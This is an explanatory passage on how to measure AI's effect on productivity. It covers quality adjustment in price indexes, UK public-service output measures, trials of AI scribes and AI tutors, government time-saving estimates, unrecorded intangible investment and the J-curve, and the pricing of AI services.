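A consultant can use AI to turn a 20-page report into a 60-page one in minutes, but the client still reads only the summary. A hedonic regression on older reports would probably count the extra pages as an improvement, because longer reports used to take more work and cost more. Statisticians could instead subtract the producer's cost of making the change from the new price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of a nail whose price rises from $1.25 to $2.00 when the maker starts galvanising it. Galvanising costs 50 cents, so the adjusted price rise is 20 percent instead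 of 60.

If quality improvements are valued by what they cost to produce, 40 extra pages that AI adds to a client's report at almost no cost will rightly add almost no measured quality. But making a forecast twice as accurate at no cost won't add any either. As AI makes improvements cheaper, cost becomes a worse guide to quality. A better test is whether the client decides anything differently or would pay more for the longer version.

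A cheaper but less personal service is harder to judge. Andreassen (2026), in *Finally! Positive AI productivity statistics*, notes that labour productivity excludes work that firms shift to their customers. If the claims office replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot and each claimant spends ten more minutes uploading documents, 4,200 claimants lose 700 hours a week, more than a sixth of the hours the staff work.

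Some claimants will also miss talking to a person. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that patients may value care even when it doesn't change their health, but leave this out of their index. Such an index would give a kind doctor and a rude one the same score if their patients lived equally long.

If the insurance office keeps both services and charges more for the telephone, customers' choices provide some evidence of how much they value speaking to a person. That evidence is lost once the office closes the telephone line. Pakes's basic argument that a hedonic index doesn't overstate consumers' gains also requires that people can still buy the old product. Even a good estimate of the average value would be wrong for many people, since some are happy not to speak to anyone.

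The newest figures are the least reliable because some errors surface only years later. Suppose only half of the office's wrong settlements come to light within a year. This year's known error rate is then 4 percent, while last year's has had time to reach its full 5 percent. The office appears to have made 4,032 correct settlements, up from 3,800 last year. That is a gain of 6.1 percent, which is larger than the gain it would show with no quality adjustment. To avoid this, the manager should compare both years after the same delay and revise the figure later.

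Early results can also understate an improvement. The death rate during the first hospital stay after a heart attack fell by nearly two percentage points between 1984 and 1991, but the death rate within a year fell by five. Cutler and colleagues had no data on longer survival for the most recent patients, so they assumed death rates stayed at the last level they observed. They expected this assumption to understate the improvement.

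### The argument over discretion

A statistician who reports a gain of 5 percent for the claims office is implicitly making a judgement about quality, because the figure is correct only if a wrong settlement is worth as much as a right one. Price statisticians make similar judgements every month. In 1995, analysts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics had to decide whether each replacement product in the CPI was equivalent to the old one. They treated 65 percent as equivalent, often correctly, and made no adjustment for them.

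However, every weight gives the measurer another chance to choose the result. In the table for the claims office, changing a single weight turns a gain of 5 percent into a loss of 2 percent. A hedonic regression involves many more choices, such as which features to include, whether to allow for brands and what form the equation should take. The National Research Council quotes researchers who accepted their model for video recorders mainly because its estimates "matched a priori expectations". If Pakes is right that coefficients needn't have the signs people expect, matching expectations isn't a good test of a model.

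Quality adjustments can rest on little evidence. In 1996 a commission appointed to study the CPI estimated that missed quality improvements and new products added 0.6 percentage points a year to measured inflation. For nine of its 27 product categories, it had no empirical evidence and relied partly on guesswork. Self-interest can also distort the evidence. Triplett, who had worked on the price indexes, recalled that car makers always reported improvements and tried to attribute too much of their price increases to quality.

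Giving analysts discretion over quality adjustments is risky, which is a reason to restrict how they adjust but not to stop adjusting. Without any adjustment, an AI tool that makes staff faster but more careless will look better than it is, and one that only makes them more accurate will appear to have no effect. The choice of weights matters even more where a service has no market price, as in much of health care and education.

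The most useful restriction is to fix the weights before anyone has seen the results. The claims manager could ask a panel of claimants and lawyers what a wrong settlement costs, and publish the answer before switching on the tool. But fixed weights go out of date. New features on video recorders had a large effect on the price at first and a much smaller one once they were common. The Bureau of Labor Statistics re-estimates its CPI models about every two years. A benchmark could set a similar timetable in advance and calculate one year's results with both the old and the new weights, so readers can see how much the change affects them.

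Publishing a range also helps, if its limits are fixed beforehand too. Cutler and colleagues repeated their calculation, valuing a year of life at $10,000 and then at $50,000. Their index was roughly constant at the low value and fell by 3.1 percent a year at the high one, so the quality-adjusted cost didn't rise in either case. In *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments* (1999), Cutler, McClellan and colleagues later reported a fall of 1 to 2 percent a year. For the claims office, the adjusted results range from +3.4 to −2.0 percent, so the manager can't say whether productivity rose or fell without better evidence on the cost of errors.

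Reporting the weight at which the conclusion changes is often clearer. Cutler and colleagues note that, with a year of life valued at $25,000, their index would have fallen even if medical costs had risen four times as much as they did. In the claims office, the gain disappears if a wrong settlement does about 47 percent as much harm as a correct one does good.

The unadjusted figure should appear next to the adjusted one, just as the National Research Council recommends reporting hedonic results both with and without brands. The manager could then report that output per hour rose by 5.0 percent before adjustment and by 1.7 percent counting only correct settlements, and that it fell if the average error costs claimants more than about half the value of a correct settlement.

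## Health care, education and government: output without a market price

The claims office belongs to an insurer that sells policies, so statisticians can start from the insurer's sales. Public hospitals, state schools and tax offices usually charge users little or nothing, so statisticians need another way to count what they produce before estimating AI's effect on their productivity. Public services account for around 20 percent of GDP in Britain.

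### Counting the cost as the output

For decades statisticians valued government services at what they cost to provide. If a ministry used 3 percent more staff, buildings and supplies, the accounts recorded 3 percent more output. Measured productivity therefore couldn't change:

$$\text{productivity} = \frac{\text{output}}{\text{inputs}} = \frac{\text{inputs}}{\text{inputs}} = 1$$

Adding an assumed profit margin to the costs doesn't help. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) points out that measured productivity then equals the margin the statisticians assumed.

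*Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (Patterson 2009) describes other unwelcome results of the convention. Extra spending always seems justified, because it is counted as extra output. And a technology that lowers costs appears to lower output. If a benefits office uses AI to process the same claims for £9 million instead of £10 million, its measured output falls by 10 percent.

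Output per hour can still change for reasons unrelated to real productivity. Suppose the office cuts its staff bill from £8 million to £7 million and spends the savings on an AI system. Its total cost is still £10 million, so its measured output hasn't changed, but hours have fallen by 12.5 percent. Measured labour productivity therefore rises by 14 percent, even if the office never uses the system.

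### Activities, weights and quality

In 2003 Britain's National Statistician asked the economist Tony Atkinson to review the problem. *The Atkinson review* (Atkinson, 2005) set out the principles that the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) still follows. Under these principles, statisticians should treat government output as much like market output as they can, and adjust it for quality, but count only the part of an outcome that the service caused.

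In practice the ONS counts activities, such as operations or school attendance, and weights each by its cost in a base period. With $a_i$ as the number of activities of type $i$, $c_i$ as the unit cost and $q$ as the change in quality, output grows by a factor of

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i \, a_i^{\text{new}}}{\sum_i c_i \, a_i^{\text{old}}} \times q$$

A hypothetical health service performs 1,000 operations at £5,000 each and 50,000 consultations at £100 each. A year later it performs 1,020 operations and 52,000 consultations. At the old unit costs, its activity has risen from £10 million to £10.3 million, or 3 percent. If average quality has fallen by 1 percent, output is up 2 percent. If the service also used 1 percent more inputs, productivity is up about 1 percent.

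Estimating the quality term requires evidence about results. Patterson describes how the ONS adjusted hospital care for waiting times and for survival in the 30 days after admission. It adjusted family doctors' work for patients' blood pressure and cholesterol. For schools, the ONS multiplied attendance by the annual change in average exam points. The heart-attack price index applied the same approach to a single disease.

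These choices affect national figures. The improved methods added an estimated 5.1 percentage points to the measured growth of UK government output between 1995 and 2005, or roughly half a point a year.

But cost is a poor proxy for value. In the invented health service, an operation counts 50 times as much as a consultation, whether or not it does 50 times as much good. The problem is worst for prevention. A cheap programme that helps people stop smoking adds little to measured output, and each cancer operation it prevents reduces that output.

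### What Britain changed in 2025

The 2025 review kept Atkinson's principles but changed many of the measures. Counting activities can give badly misleading results when a service reorganises. Britain replaced six benefits with a single payment called Universal Credit, so one case file took the place of several. According to the UK Statistics Authority, if the ONS had counted files and given each the same cost, productivity could have appeared to fall by up to 86 percent. The ONS abandoned the measure in 2018 and went back to counting costs. The review's solution was to weight each type of case by the value of the benefits it pays out and adjust the result for fraud and error.

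AI will cause similar problems wherever it replaces an expensive way of doing something with a cheap one. If a phone call costs £8 and a chatbot session costs 50 pence, moving an enquiry from phone to chatbot cuts its cost-weighted output by 94 percent, even if the citizen gets the same answer. The review recommends giving equal weights to services of equal value. The ONS already does this for hospital procedures that patients can have with or without an overnight stay.

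Activity-based output measures still cover public services unevenly. The UK Statistics Authority lists health care, education, social care, courts and prisons, tax administration and benefits administration among the services that have them. In policing and defence, output was still assumed to equal inputs when the review appeared. A benchmark built on these statistics could therefore detect a gain from AI in a tax office but not in a police force. The administrative data also arrive about two years late, so the ONS has begun to publish quicker, experimental estimates.

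Britain will soon have to include quality adjustments for public services in GDP as part of its move to new international accounting standards. The value assigned to an exam point will then affect the national growth rate as well as a specialist series.

### Doctors with AI note-takers

Health care has the best evidence on how an AI tool affects a service without a market price, because researchers have tested one product, the AI scribe, in randomized trials. The scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note the doctor would otherwise write.

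*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial with 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months, a third had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third to its rival Nabla, and a third to neither. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5 percent with Nabla (interval from 1.8 to 17.2 percent) and by a statistically insignificant 1.7 percent with DAX, both relative to the control group.

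These averages include many visits in which physicians did not use the scribe. They used Nabla in 29.5 percent of visits and DAX in 33.5 percent, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that about 15 percent of those with access never used their scribe. If all of Nabla's effect came from the visits where physicians used it, it cut the writing time for those notes by about a third (9.5 ÷ 0.295), though the interval runs from about 6 to 58 percent. Hospitals need the 9.5 percent average to decide whether to buy the tool and the estimate for visits where it was used to decide whether to encourage its use.

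*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin in which 66 doctors and other practitioners used an AI scribe called Abridge for a median of 71 percent of their notes. They were randomly assigned to start using it in week 1, 7 or 13. The scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day. It also seemed to save half an hour of work outside normal hours, but when Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3 percent of observations, this fell to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

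Saving twenty minutes of an eight-hour day, or 4.2 percent, could raise the number of visits by at most about 4.4 percent, by the formula from the claims office. Observed gains are smaller. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* describes a study by Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems. Those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw about half a patient more per week. A clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would save 48 minutes, and half of a 30-minute visit would take about 15 of them.

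Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (2026) reports that across 198,000 emergency department visits, AI scribes cut documentation by 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes by 3.3, but neither increased visits per hour. An emergency doctor who finishes a note early may still have to wait for a bed or a test result. Neither study assigned scribes at random, so the figures for visits are less reliable than those for note time.

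The effect on the doctors themselves is more striking. In Wisconsin, 35 percent reported high work exhaustion with the scribe, compared with 56 percent without it. Both UCLA groups also reported less exhaustion and a lighter task load. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* had already found that burnout at six health systems fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent within 30 days, but it was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The randomized results are more convincing, though the trials were short and participants knew whether they had a scribe. A systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, still rates the certainty of the evidence as limited.

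Less exhaustion is a benefit, but it isn't output. It may raise output later if fewer doctors quit or cut their hours, which a hospital can check in its staff records.

Faster notes are also worth less if they contain more mistakes. UCLA physicians reported that they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". In Wisconsin, a language model graded nearly 8,000 notes and gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of standardized visits. The human notes were better on every measure, including accuracy and thoroughness. In a clinic, though, a doctor should correct the draft before signing it, so the relevant error rate is the one after that check.

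The clearest saving at Wisconsin came from reduced use of remote human scribes, not from doctors' time. The number of practitioners using these scribes fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. Producing notes more cheaply raises productivity even if doctors see no more patients, provided the notes are as good and the saving exceeds the price of the AI licences.

### More care or fuller coding

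American doctors bill in relative value units (RVUs), which are weights that determine how much each service pays. RVUs are a convenient measure of output because they count a long, complicated visit as more than a short one. But the weight depends on billing codes, which are based on the note from the visit, so an AI scribe that writes the note can change measured output even if the care stays the same.

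Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, before and after adoption. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, and had 0.80 more visits. UCSF gives these as increases of 5.8 and 2.8 percent. Dividing one by the other shows how much more each visit brought in:

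$$\frac{1.058}{1.028} \approx 1.029$$

About half of the increase came from additional visits and half from billing about 3 percent more per visit. The additional visits are probably output, unless the patients would otherwise have seen another doctor. The higher billing per visit could mean that doctors did more for each patient, recorded work they used to leave out, or billed for more work than they did. Holmgren and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

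A change in how visits are coded can raise measured productivity even if care stays the same. Suppose a clinic has 100 visits, 60 with a code that pays $100 and 40 with one that pays $140, for $11,600 in total. More detailed notes then move ten visits to the higher code, and revenue rises to $12,000. Neither fee has changed, so a price index that follows each code shows no inflation, and measured output rises 3.4 percent. If the patients got the same care, the clinic has raised its price by 3.4 percent and its output has not changed.

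Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, collect reports of larger changes. Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 11 percent more physician RVUs and 14 percent more of the diagnoses that insurers use to adjust payments for risk. At a Texas cancer practice, diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. The software would not have changed how many diseases patients had, so most of that last increase must be a change in recording.

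The extra codes needn't be dishonest. Busy doctors often omit long-standing conditions, and Dai and colleagues note that the added codes often describe details that were already true. In Wisconsin, professional coders scored how well notes supported the diagnoses on the bill, giving notes written with AI 6.9 out of 10 and other notes 5.9. But a more accurate description of a visit doesn't mean the patient received more care.

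Nobody has established how much of the rise in coding intensity is unjustified, and the people with the strongest opinions have money at stake. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* cites an estimate from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company on the insurers' side, that AI-enabled billing practices have added about $2.3 billion to health spending. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls accusations of inappropriate coding unsubstantiated. There seems to be less disagreement in private about whether coding has become more intense. The head of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all accept that scribes have this effect. Coding was also becoming more intense before scribes were common. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital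 Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* finds a shift to higher codes at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024, and says the shift probably reflects better documentation.

Insurers have begun to respond. In October 2025 Cigna started automatically paying for many high-level visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly justified the code. Billing per visit can therefore rise when clinics buy scribes and fall when insurers react, without any change in what happens to patients.

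A defensible measure for a clinic would be completed visits per hour worked by all clinical and clerical staff, including evening work at home. It should give each type of visit a fixed weight based on the patient's reason for coming, recorded before the scribe is switched on. Auditors should compare a random sample of notes with the recordings, and the clinic should report repeat visits within two weeks, which the Wisconsin trial tracked. For a hospital or a whole health system, the British method is better. It weights treatments by cost and adjusts for survival, health gain and waiting times. Neither measure should use the number of diagnoses in the notes to measure how sick patients are.

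### Lessons, grades and learning

A school can measure its output by the lessons it teaches, the grades its pupils receive or how much they learn. Three randomized trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, show how much the results depend on the measure chosen.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is enough to move a middling pupil to about the 60th percentile, and is more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning platform Khan Academy. Pupils given an AI tutor seldom used it, and their gains were small, about as large as those the platform produces without one. *The Effects of Course-Integrated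 AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, which would move a middling student down to about the 36th percentile.

If the timetable is the same with and without a tutor, a count of lessons would show no effect from AI in Sierra Leone, Tennessee or the American university.

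Grades do change when students use an AI tutor, but not only because of how much they learn. A student who lets the tutor do the homework may get a better grade and learn less. An instructor who expects more from students with AI may give lower grades for equally good work. The fall in grades at the university suggests that access to a tutor can do harm, but grades alone can't show whether the students knew less at the end of the course.

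A test comes closer to measuring learning, so the result from Sierra Leone is the most encouraging of the three. But it is the company's result about its own product, and it covers eight weeks, so it does not show how long the pupils will remember what they learned. The contrast with Tennessee suggests that it matters who puts the tutor to use. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while in Tennessee the tutor was available but mostly ignored. The two trials also differ in country, product and pupils, so this is only a hypothesis.

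It is hard to convert a test score gain into a percentage of output, because the result depends on how many easy questions the test includes. Under the British method, 1 percent more exam points counts as 1 percent more education. Suppose a test has an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations is 2.6 points, or 4.3 percent. If the examiners drop 30 easy one-point questions that every pupil gets right, the average before the gain is 30, and the same improvement in learning counts as 8.7 percent.

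The meaning of a point can also change over time. The 2025 review leaves open whether a point in the GCSE, the exam that English pupils take at 16, was worth the same in 1998 as in 2023. It added pupils' well-being to the quality adjustment because schools do more than prepare people for exams.

For a school, a defensible measure is the gain in learning per hour worked by teachers and other staff. In a trial of an AI tutor, researchers should choose the test beforehand, and pupils should take it without AI some months after the tutoring ends. The analysis should compare all pupils offered the tutor, including those who ignored it, with similar pupils who had no access. The result should be reported in standard deviations or test points, because a percentage depends on where the test's scale starts.

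### Minutes saved in government offices

Much government work consists of emails, meetings and documents rather than treatment or teaching. In late 2024 the UK's Government Digital Service gave about 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Users in the three-month trial estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the service's 2025 report. That would be about 95 hours over a year of 220 working days, or nearly 13 of those days.

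The Department for Business and Trade ran a separate trial of Copilot in the same months, with 1,000 licences, and its 2025 evaluation was less favourable. Most users were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity. On a few tasks set by the department, people with Copilot wrote emails and summaries slightly faster and better, produced slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately.

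The two results are compatible because one measures how much time users thought they saved and the other measures whether the department got more done. Neither measures what citizens received, and both concern a tool from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what today's agents could do for the civil service.

The 26 minutes are also uncertain as a measure of time saved. Developers in METR's study believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and the design of a questionnaire can make such errors worse. Parker (2026) explains in *Measuring up* that some public-sector studies don't let people answer that a task took longer with AI. If half the staff save 20 minutes a day and the other half lose 20, the true average saving is zero. But if those who lost time can only tick "no time saved", the survey shows an average saving of ten minutes.

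### From minutes to billions

Estimates for the whole public sector usually multiply the staff time AI could save by what staff cost. Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025) traces one such estimate, from the Tony Blair Institute and the technology company Faculty. That estimate puts savings at £58 billion of the £176 billion spent each year on public-sector staff, which implies that AI could free a third of all paid time. Subtracting the estimated cost of the technology leaves £40 billion a year.

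The government's own figure is £45 billion a year, which covers digital technology in general rather than AI alone. It came without a published source, according to Connected by Data, which was told that about £36 billion was workforce productivity and the rest mostly fraud reduction and redesigned services. Microsoft mentions the £45 billion when it describes the time that AI could save civil servants, so readers can easily link time savings reported in a survey to budget savings of that size. A third estimate, of up to £38 billion a year by 2030, comes from Public First's *Generative AI could save UK’s public sector up to £38 billion*, which Google Cloud commissioned. It combines modelling with a poll of 415 public administration workers.

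Two of the three totals rest mainly on the assumption that freed time is worth what the government pays for it, so the totals don't confirm one another as much as they seem to. The wage bill used as the base can also vary. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce* puts the public-sector wage bill at £240 billion, a third of which would be £80 billion.

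The Copilot trial provides a rough check on the £45 billion figure. Twenty-six minutes is about 5.9 percent of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. If every one of Britain's nearly 6 million public employees saved that much, even those who spend little time in Outlook, such as nurses, firefighters and teachers, the time would be worth about £14 billion a year. That is less than a third of £45 billion, before subtracting the cost of the software.

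Even £14 billion would be the value of time saved, not money in the Treasury. The government saves cash only if it pays for fewer hours. If staff use the time to handle more cases, citizens get more service but the budget stays the same, so a minister can't count the same hour as both extra service and a cash saving. Time saved in one place may also create work elsewhere. *An Old Challenge in the New Era* (Hoskins, 2025) gives the example of police who use AI to write witness statements. If the statements are less accurate, prosecutors must check them and courts must deal with challenges, which may slow the criminal justice system as a whole.

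The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, reviewed estimates of this kind in a May 2026 briefing. According to Parker's summary, its main criticism is that studies measure time or cost without showing clearly how these translate into better services. They rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology. Headlines give one positive number where the research gave a wide range, and AI companies shape much of the research. Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* adds that few studies track AI use over time. *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* (Eichler, 2026) reports the institute's warning that a single estimate can drive decisions worth billions of pounds.

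These criticisms are well founded, but they don't show that the gains are small. The institute's own research with social workers found that AI transcription might improve the speed and quality of their work. The outcome depends partly on managers, some of whom hinted that they would use the saved time to raise caseloads, which could increase output or drive staff away. The government is setting up an AI Economics Institute and trying out new measurement methods, which Parker welcomes.

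For an office that decides cases, such as benefits, tax or passports, a defensible measure already exists in outline: correct decisions per hour of staff and contractor time, weighted by type of case. A decision should get the same weight whether a person or a chatbot dealt with the citizen. The office should take error rates from audits and successful appeals, and publish waiting times alongside the measure. A ministry that mainly writes policy has no comparable unit to count. It can test whether AI helps its staff write a briefing faster, with graders who don't know which version involved AI, but it should report the result as a gain on that task, not as a productivity gain.

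## Unrecorded investment and delayed gains

Some of the hours people work this year pay off only in later years. The claims office got 3,800 settlements a week right before the AI tool arrived and 3,864 afterwards, in the same 4,000 hours, a gain of 1.7 percent. Suppose that 200 of those hours now go into building a new system around the tool. Staff clean up old claim files so that the AI can search them, write test cases, train colleagues and redesign the approval procedure. None of this settles a claim this week, so only 3,800 hours go into current production:

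$$\frac{3{,}864 / 3{,}800}{3{,}800 / 4{,}000} - 1 \approx 7.0\%$$

The 7.0 percent figure assumes that the system built in the 200 hours has lasting value, about equal to that of the work the office gave up to build it. At its current rate, the office would have produced 203 more correct settlements in that time. Adding them to the 3,864 gives 4,067, which is 7.0 percent above 3,800. If the system is worth only half as much, the gain is 4.4 percent. If nobody ever uses it, the 200 hours count only as time spent adopting AI, and the gain is 1.7 percent.

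Some of the work may also be upkeep. If staff have to spend 100 of the 200 hours every week retesting the system because the vendor keeps changing the model, those hours belong to current production, and the gain is 4.3 percent. Reclassifying hours as investment can only raise the measured gain, so the manager should have to show what the hours produced.

### Assets recorded as expenses

Data, tests, training and new procedures are intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form. Statisticians count a machine built by a factory as output, but when an insurer spends the same amount on retraining its staff, they count the hours and no product. *Counting AI*, an article from the US think tank Brookings, says that firms adopting AI also build datasets, prompt libraries and internal evaluation systems, and that current rules treat most of this spending as an operating cost. It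 cites research that found US businesses were spending about $800 billion a year on uncounted intangibles as of 2003, long before generative AI.

Investment often goes unrecorded even when a firm buys the work from another firm. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys used records of transactions between Belgian businesses to measure what firms spend on software, research, design, training and organisation. Firms rarely record this spending as investment and often book it as an intermediate input, like electricity. Their inputs therefore look too large for their output, which makes their measured TFP too low.

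### How the J-curve arises

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out what this does to productivity figures over time. Unrecorded capital distorts both the output and the inputs in the TFP calculation. While firms are building it, it is an output that statisticians miss, so measured TFP growth is too low. Once firms are using it, it is an input that statisticians miss, so measured TFP growth is too high. The total error is roughly

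$$\text{measured} - \text{true TFP growth} \approx s_K \, g_K - s_I \, g_I$$

Here $g_I$ is the growth rate of unrecorded investment, and $g_K$ is the growth rate of the services from unrecorded capital already in place. The weights $s_I$ and $s_K$ are the values of that investment and those services as shares of recorded output.

Early on, firms have little of the new capital, so unrecorded investment affects measured TFP growth more than the capital's services do. If unrecorded investment is 2 percent of output and grows by 20 percent a year, while the capital's services are 1 percent of output and grow by 10 percent, measured TFP growth is 0.3 percentage points too low. Years later, the services might be 4 percent of output and growing by 5 percent, while investment is 3 percent of output and growing by 2 percent. Measured growth is then about 0.14 points too high. Plotted over time, the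 error dips and then rises in a rough J shape. It disappears when investment and capital settle into steady growth, even though the capital remains unrecorded.

Suppose the claims office goes through the whole curve in three steps. The new system works, and once it is finished, staff correctly process 3 percent more claims per hour than they did while building it. Staff hours are the only recorded input.

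| | Before the tool | While building | After building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent settling claims | 4,000 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| Hours spent building | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Correct settlements | 3,800 | 3,864 | 4,189 |
| Recorded change in output per hour | | +1.7% | +8.4% |
| Change if the new system counts as output | | +7.0% | +3.0% |
| Change in TFP if its services also count as an input | | +7.0% | 0% |

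The office's efficiency improved in the middle period, and the final 3 percent is a return on the hours it had invested earlier. The recorded figures make it look as though most of the progress came in the last period.

Recorded productivity would rebound even if the system were useless. If the office stopped building a system that nobody used, the 200 hours would go back to settling claims, correct settlements would rise from 3,864 to 4,067, and recorded productivity would rise by 5.3 percent. A rise after a dip therefore doesn't alone show that the system helped.

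### Estimates for software

Because nobody records these assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer their value from share prices. In their model, any market value above a firm's recorded assets reflects unrecorded assets and the cost of putting new equipment to use. In the published article, they find that counting the intangibles tied to computer hardware and software puts US TFP at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official level.

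The working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), gives separate estimates for software, hardware, and research and development (R&D). It assumes that each dollar of software or hardware adds $10 to a firm's market value, based on an earlier estimate of about $12 with a standard error of $4. Correcting for software alone raised estimated TFP by 18.2 percent at the start of 2017, and correcting for hardware raised it by 4.4 percent at the end of 2016. R&D needed almost no correction, although a dollar of it was worth two to three dollars on the stock market. Firms had invested in R&D at a steady rate for decades, so the unrecorded output and unrecorded input roughly cancelled out.

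For hardware, software and R&D together, the working paper's correction was 22 percent at the end of 2017. The published figure is about a quarter lower, even though leaving out R&D should hardly matter. A simplified form of the model shows why the results move so easily. Annual TFP growth is understated by

$$m \times s \times (g_I - g_K)$$

where $s$ is recorded investment as a share of output and $m$ is the unrecorded investment that comes with each recorded dollar. Suppose software investment is 2 percent of output and grows three points faster than the capital stock. With $m$ at 9, which corresponds to the $10 assumption, TFP growth is understated by 0.54 points a year. With $m$ at 2, the error is 0.12 points.

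Share prices are also an unreliable guide to $m$. They reflect market power and investors' hopes as well as useful procedures, and the working paper's estimates for R&D varied a lot from year to year. If the share prices of AI users halved, the method would record a large loss of intangible capital, even though the firms would still have the same data and trained staff. The direction of the error for software is more credible than its size. The Standard's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* reports UN figures in which investment in software and databases grew by 7.3 percent a year in real terms from 2013 to 2023, faster than any other kind of intangible investment. The early part of a J-curve requires rapid growth of this kind.

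### AI in the national accounts

Countries compile GDP according to an international standard, the System of National Accounts, and its 2025 revision covers some of what is missing. *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, Strassner's presentation for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes the two main changes. AI gets its own category within computer software, so countries can report it separately. Data become a produced asset if they are recorded and stored digitally and bring an economic benefit when used in production.

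The AI category makes AI easier to see but adds little to GDP, since software already counted as investment. Counting data as an asset does add to GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, summarises two papers by its staff in *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) estimates that the US economy grew 0.07 percentage points a year faster from 2002 to 2024 when data that firms produce for their own use count as an asset. The effect is small for the whole economy, but *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Santiago Calderón, Samuels and Garner, 2026) finds that the change raises the contribution of IT-related capital to GDP growth by about a third.

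The new standard still treats training and redesigned procedures as current costs. Suppose 80 of the claims office's 200 hours go into data and software tests and 120 into training and the new approval procedure. A statistician following the standard would count only the 80 hours as investment and report a gain of 3.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent if none of the 200 hours were counted and 7.0 percent if all of them were.

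Statisticians value data and software that a firm makes for itself by adding up the production costs, mainly staff time. According to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, US businesses invested $97.4 billion in software built in-house in 2024, up from $75.3 billion in 2020. If AI lets a team build a $1 million program for $600,000, recorded investment falls by 40 percent even though the program is the same. A price index that also fell by 40 percent would correct this, but one based on programmers' wages would not, so AI would appear to have reduced investment. Cost-based figures for public services have the same flaw.

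Fleming (2024) estimates that existing figures understate the fall in software prices by 4.4 percentage points. In-house software is only about 0.3 percent of US GDP, so even if the error were that large every year, correcting it would add less than 0.02 points to annual growth. The same correction could be very large for a software company.

### Pricing a service that keeps changing

AI services are hard to deflate because it isn't obvious what the buyer is paying for. Vendors often charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Suppose a vendor halves its price per token, but the new model uses three times as many tokens to draft a letter, and 90 percent of its letters are usable instead of 60 percent:

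| Unit | Change in price |
|---|---|
| One token | −50% |
| One letter | +50% |
| One usable letter | 0% |

The last unit is the closest to what an insurer wants, but price lists don't include it. Many improvements also come without any change in price. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that AI systems can get much better through fine-tuning and user feedback while the subscription costs the same. They also note that vendors add AI to products such as Microsoft 365, where an improvement should in principle show up as a lower quality-adjusted price.

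Brookings suggests adjusting the price indexes with benchmark scores and reliability data. Reliability on the buyer's own work seems the safer choice. Models that score about 80 percent on public tasks can score about 60 percent on harder ones, so the choice of test could change the price index as much as a real improvement would.

If the price index for AI services misses improvements in quality, productivity gains made by AI companies can be credited to the sectors that buy their services. Suppose insurers spend 1 percent of the value of their output on AI services, and the index misses a 30 percent improvement in a year. The growth of their AI inputs is then understated by about 30 percentage points and their TFP growth is overstated by about 0.3 points, while the output of AI companies is understated. The two errors cancel in GDP, except for AI services traded abroad or sold to consumers.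 Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) make a similar argument about microprocessors in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* The statistics had substantially understated how fast microprocessor prices were falling, but this had little effect on GDP.

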